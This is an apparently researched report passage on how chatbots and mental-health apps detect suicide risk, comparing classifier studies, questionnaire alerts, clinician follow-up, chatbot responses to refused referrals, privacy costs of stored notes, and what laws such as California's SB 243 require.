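General questions are poor at detecting suicide risk. In *Assessing the Need for Mental Health Support From Free-Text Responses*, Wiebel, Eijsbroek and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of a model to judge from people's written answers how much support they needed. One version used only the answer to "How is your mental health?" The other also used answers to an explicit question about suicidal thoughts and a question about medical history, along with the words people chose to describe their mood. The table shows how closely each version's ratings matched standard questionnaires for 212 people.

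| Correlation with | Open question only | With the added questions |
|---|---|---|
| Depression score | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Anxiety score | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Suicidality score | 0.46 | 0.62 |

The open question identified depression and anxiety almost as well as the full set did, but much of the information about suicide appeared only when the researchers asked for more. The explicit question about suicide is the most likely reason, though the study added the other inputs too. Answering all the questions took a median of less than five minutes. Wiebel and colleagues also cite meta-analyses and reviews in which asking about suicide did not appear to cause or increase suicidal thoughts.

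Answers such as "no, never" mean nothing without the question, and the study's model improved when the researchers put the question in front of each answer. A classifier that reads only the user's side of a chat could receive "yes, sometimes" without the question about suicide that the chatbot had just asked.

These participants had to confirm that the survey was anonymous and that no one could contact them about their answers. People may be less frank when their answers could lead someone to call them.

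In Sona's second group, all 650 participants answered a standard questionnaire item about thoughts of being better off dead or of hurting oneself, and 133 (20.5%) reported having them at least sometimes. Over the study, the questionnaire produced 234 alerts, compared with 50 from monitoring conversations. The two counts aren't directly comparable, since everyone got the question and only some people brought the subject up themselves. But they suggest that a service relying on people to raise the subject would hear from far fewer of them.

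Clinicians typically started calling within minutes but reached only 73 of the 172 people who had triggered an alert (42.4%). They completed 71 follow-up assessments, 30 of which were negative. In the first group, 15 of the 22 people who had reported such thoughts on the questionnaire answered no to all four of the clinician's main screening questions. Some of these were probably false alarms, since the questionnaire item is broad. Others may have come from people who would tell an app something they wouldn't tell a stranger on the phone.

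Only one assessment found someone who was having suicidal thoughts at the time. That person had not responded to calls, emails or texts after the first alert, and answered a text only after a second alert a month later. The clinician asked the county crisis service to check on them, and police agreed to the request and made contact in person. The participant denied any intent and stayed at home. It is hard to say whether this was a rescue or an unwelcome visit, and a service that asks everyone will have to accept some visits of each kind.

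Seven participants gave interviews. They generally appreciated hearing from a human, but several were surprised by the call, even though the app had warned them it might happen. One was uneasy about giving an emergency contact's number to an unexpected caller. Participants suggested putting the warning on its own page at sign-up, which would cost almost nothing.

Sona's chatbot also has instructions to ask a direct safety question when several indirect signs occur together, such as hopelessness, feeling like a burden and giving away possessions. This is the most direct remedy for indirect language in any of these systems, but the study didn't report how often the chatbot asked or how people answered.

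General chatbots now ask about suicidal intent or safety fairly often. In one simulated conversation in *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026), a teenage girl opened by saying that everyone would be better off without her. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 both asked about suicidal intent in their first reply. For *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026), Nepal, Heo and colleagues ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots in September 2026. A third of the conversations opened with a passive wish to be dead, such as wanting to fall asleep and never wake up. The chatbots recommended outside help in 99.7% of first replies and also asked about the user's safety in 72.6%. The openings followed the wording of a clinical scale, so chatbots might do worse with vaguer hints, but these results are much better than those of older models.

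When the scripted user then refused the help, Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped recommending it after the first refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash usually kept recommending it through all ten refusals. Neither approach looks right, because the Claude models kept asking about safety but rarely mentioned outside help again, while Gemini repeated the advice but hardly ever asked about safety once the user had changed the subject. Of 8,818 replies that urged the user to seek help, only 173 (2.0%) asked what was stopping them. Asking would probably bring out the missing facts, such as a fear of being hospitalized or a bad experience with a helpline.

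### Using earlier messages

Sometimes the user has already supplied the missing fact in an earlier chat. Sona's classifier receives stored notes about the user and summaries of up to five previous conversations. It may use these only to interpret the current conversation and can't raise an alert on old evidence alone. This should prevent one bad week from triggering calls for months. But it also means that a user who was explicit last week and is quiet today won't trigger an alert.

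The loss of privacy is clear but hard to quantify. A passing remark about wanting to disappear becomes a stored health record, which a partner who shares the account, a hacker or a court might later read. Sona's alerts also go to clinicians through Slack, a commercial messaging service, so one more company handles them. Anonymity is part of what draws people to chatbots in a crisis, so some users will probably say less if they learn about the stored notes. But one of Sona's interviewees respected the app more after realizing that someone was monitoring it.

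Designers can reduce the privacy risk. The language model that Wiebel and colleagues used is small enough to run on a health provider's own computers, so the text doesn't have to be sent outside the provider. Keeping a short summary instead of the full chat also helps, as does deleting it after a fixed time.

Privacy protections in Noora's agreements with the Indian government forbid it to send patient data to commercial labeling firms, so its own busy clinicians have to do all the labeling. This is one reason its dataset has only 769 messages.

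### What the law requires

California's SB 243, which covers companion chatbots, took effect on January 1, 2026. According to Krishnan and colleagues, operators must use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", refer users who express such thoughts to crisis services, and report to the state every year from July 1, 2027.

Nepal and colleagues found that every chatbot they tested referred users who were direct, so the duty to refer seems easy to meet in those cases. They point out that current laws don't specify what a chatbot should do when the user refuses the referral.

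The duty to measure could be more demanding. Krishnan and colleagues see it as a reason to grade severity instead of only raising a yes-or-no flag. By their summary, the law doesn't expressly require operators to count the people their systems failed to recognize. A regulator could read that requirement into the word "evidence-based", since it is hard to see what evidence supports a method whose miss rate nobody has measured. An operator could equally argue that using a published questionnaire is enough. Only the first reading would require operators to count the people who hinted and were missed.

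Jagga and colleagues note that under US Food and Drug Administration guidance, whether software counts as a regulated device depends partly on whether a professional can review the basis for its recommendations. This favors systems like TRACE, whose rules a clinician can read, but the guidance concerns transparency, not missed cases.

A regulator that wanted to set a maximum miss rate would have few precedents to follow. Patwardhan says there is no authoritative consensus on acceptable error rates for tools that advise adults remotely about symptoms other than injuries. Verily based its 5% limit for urgent cases partly on guidance from trauma surgeons.

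Requiring companies to look for missed cases would be simpler and needn't be expensive. In the Ash audit by Stamatis and colleagues, clinicians had to read fewer than 1,000 of the 20,000 conversations, which any company with millions of users can afford.
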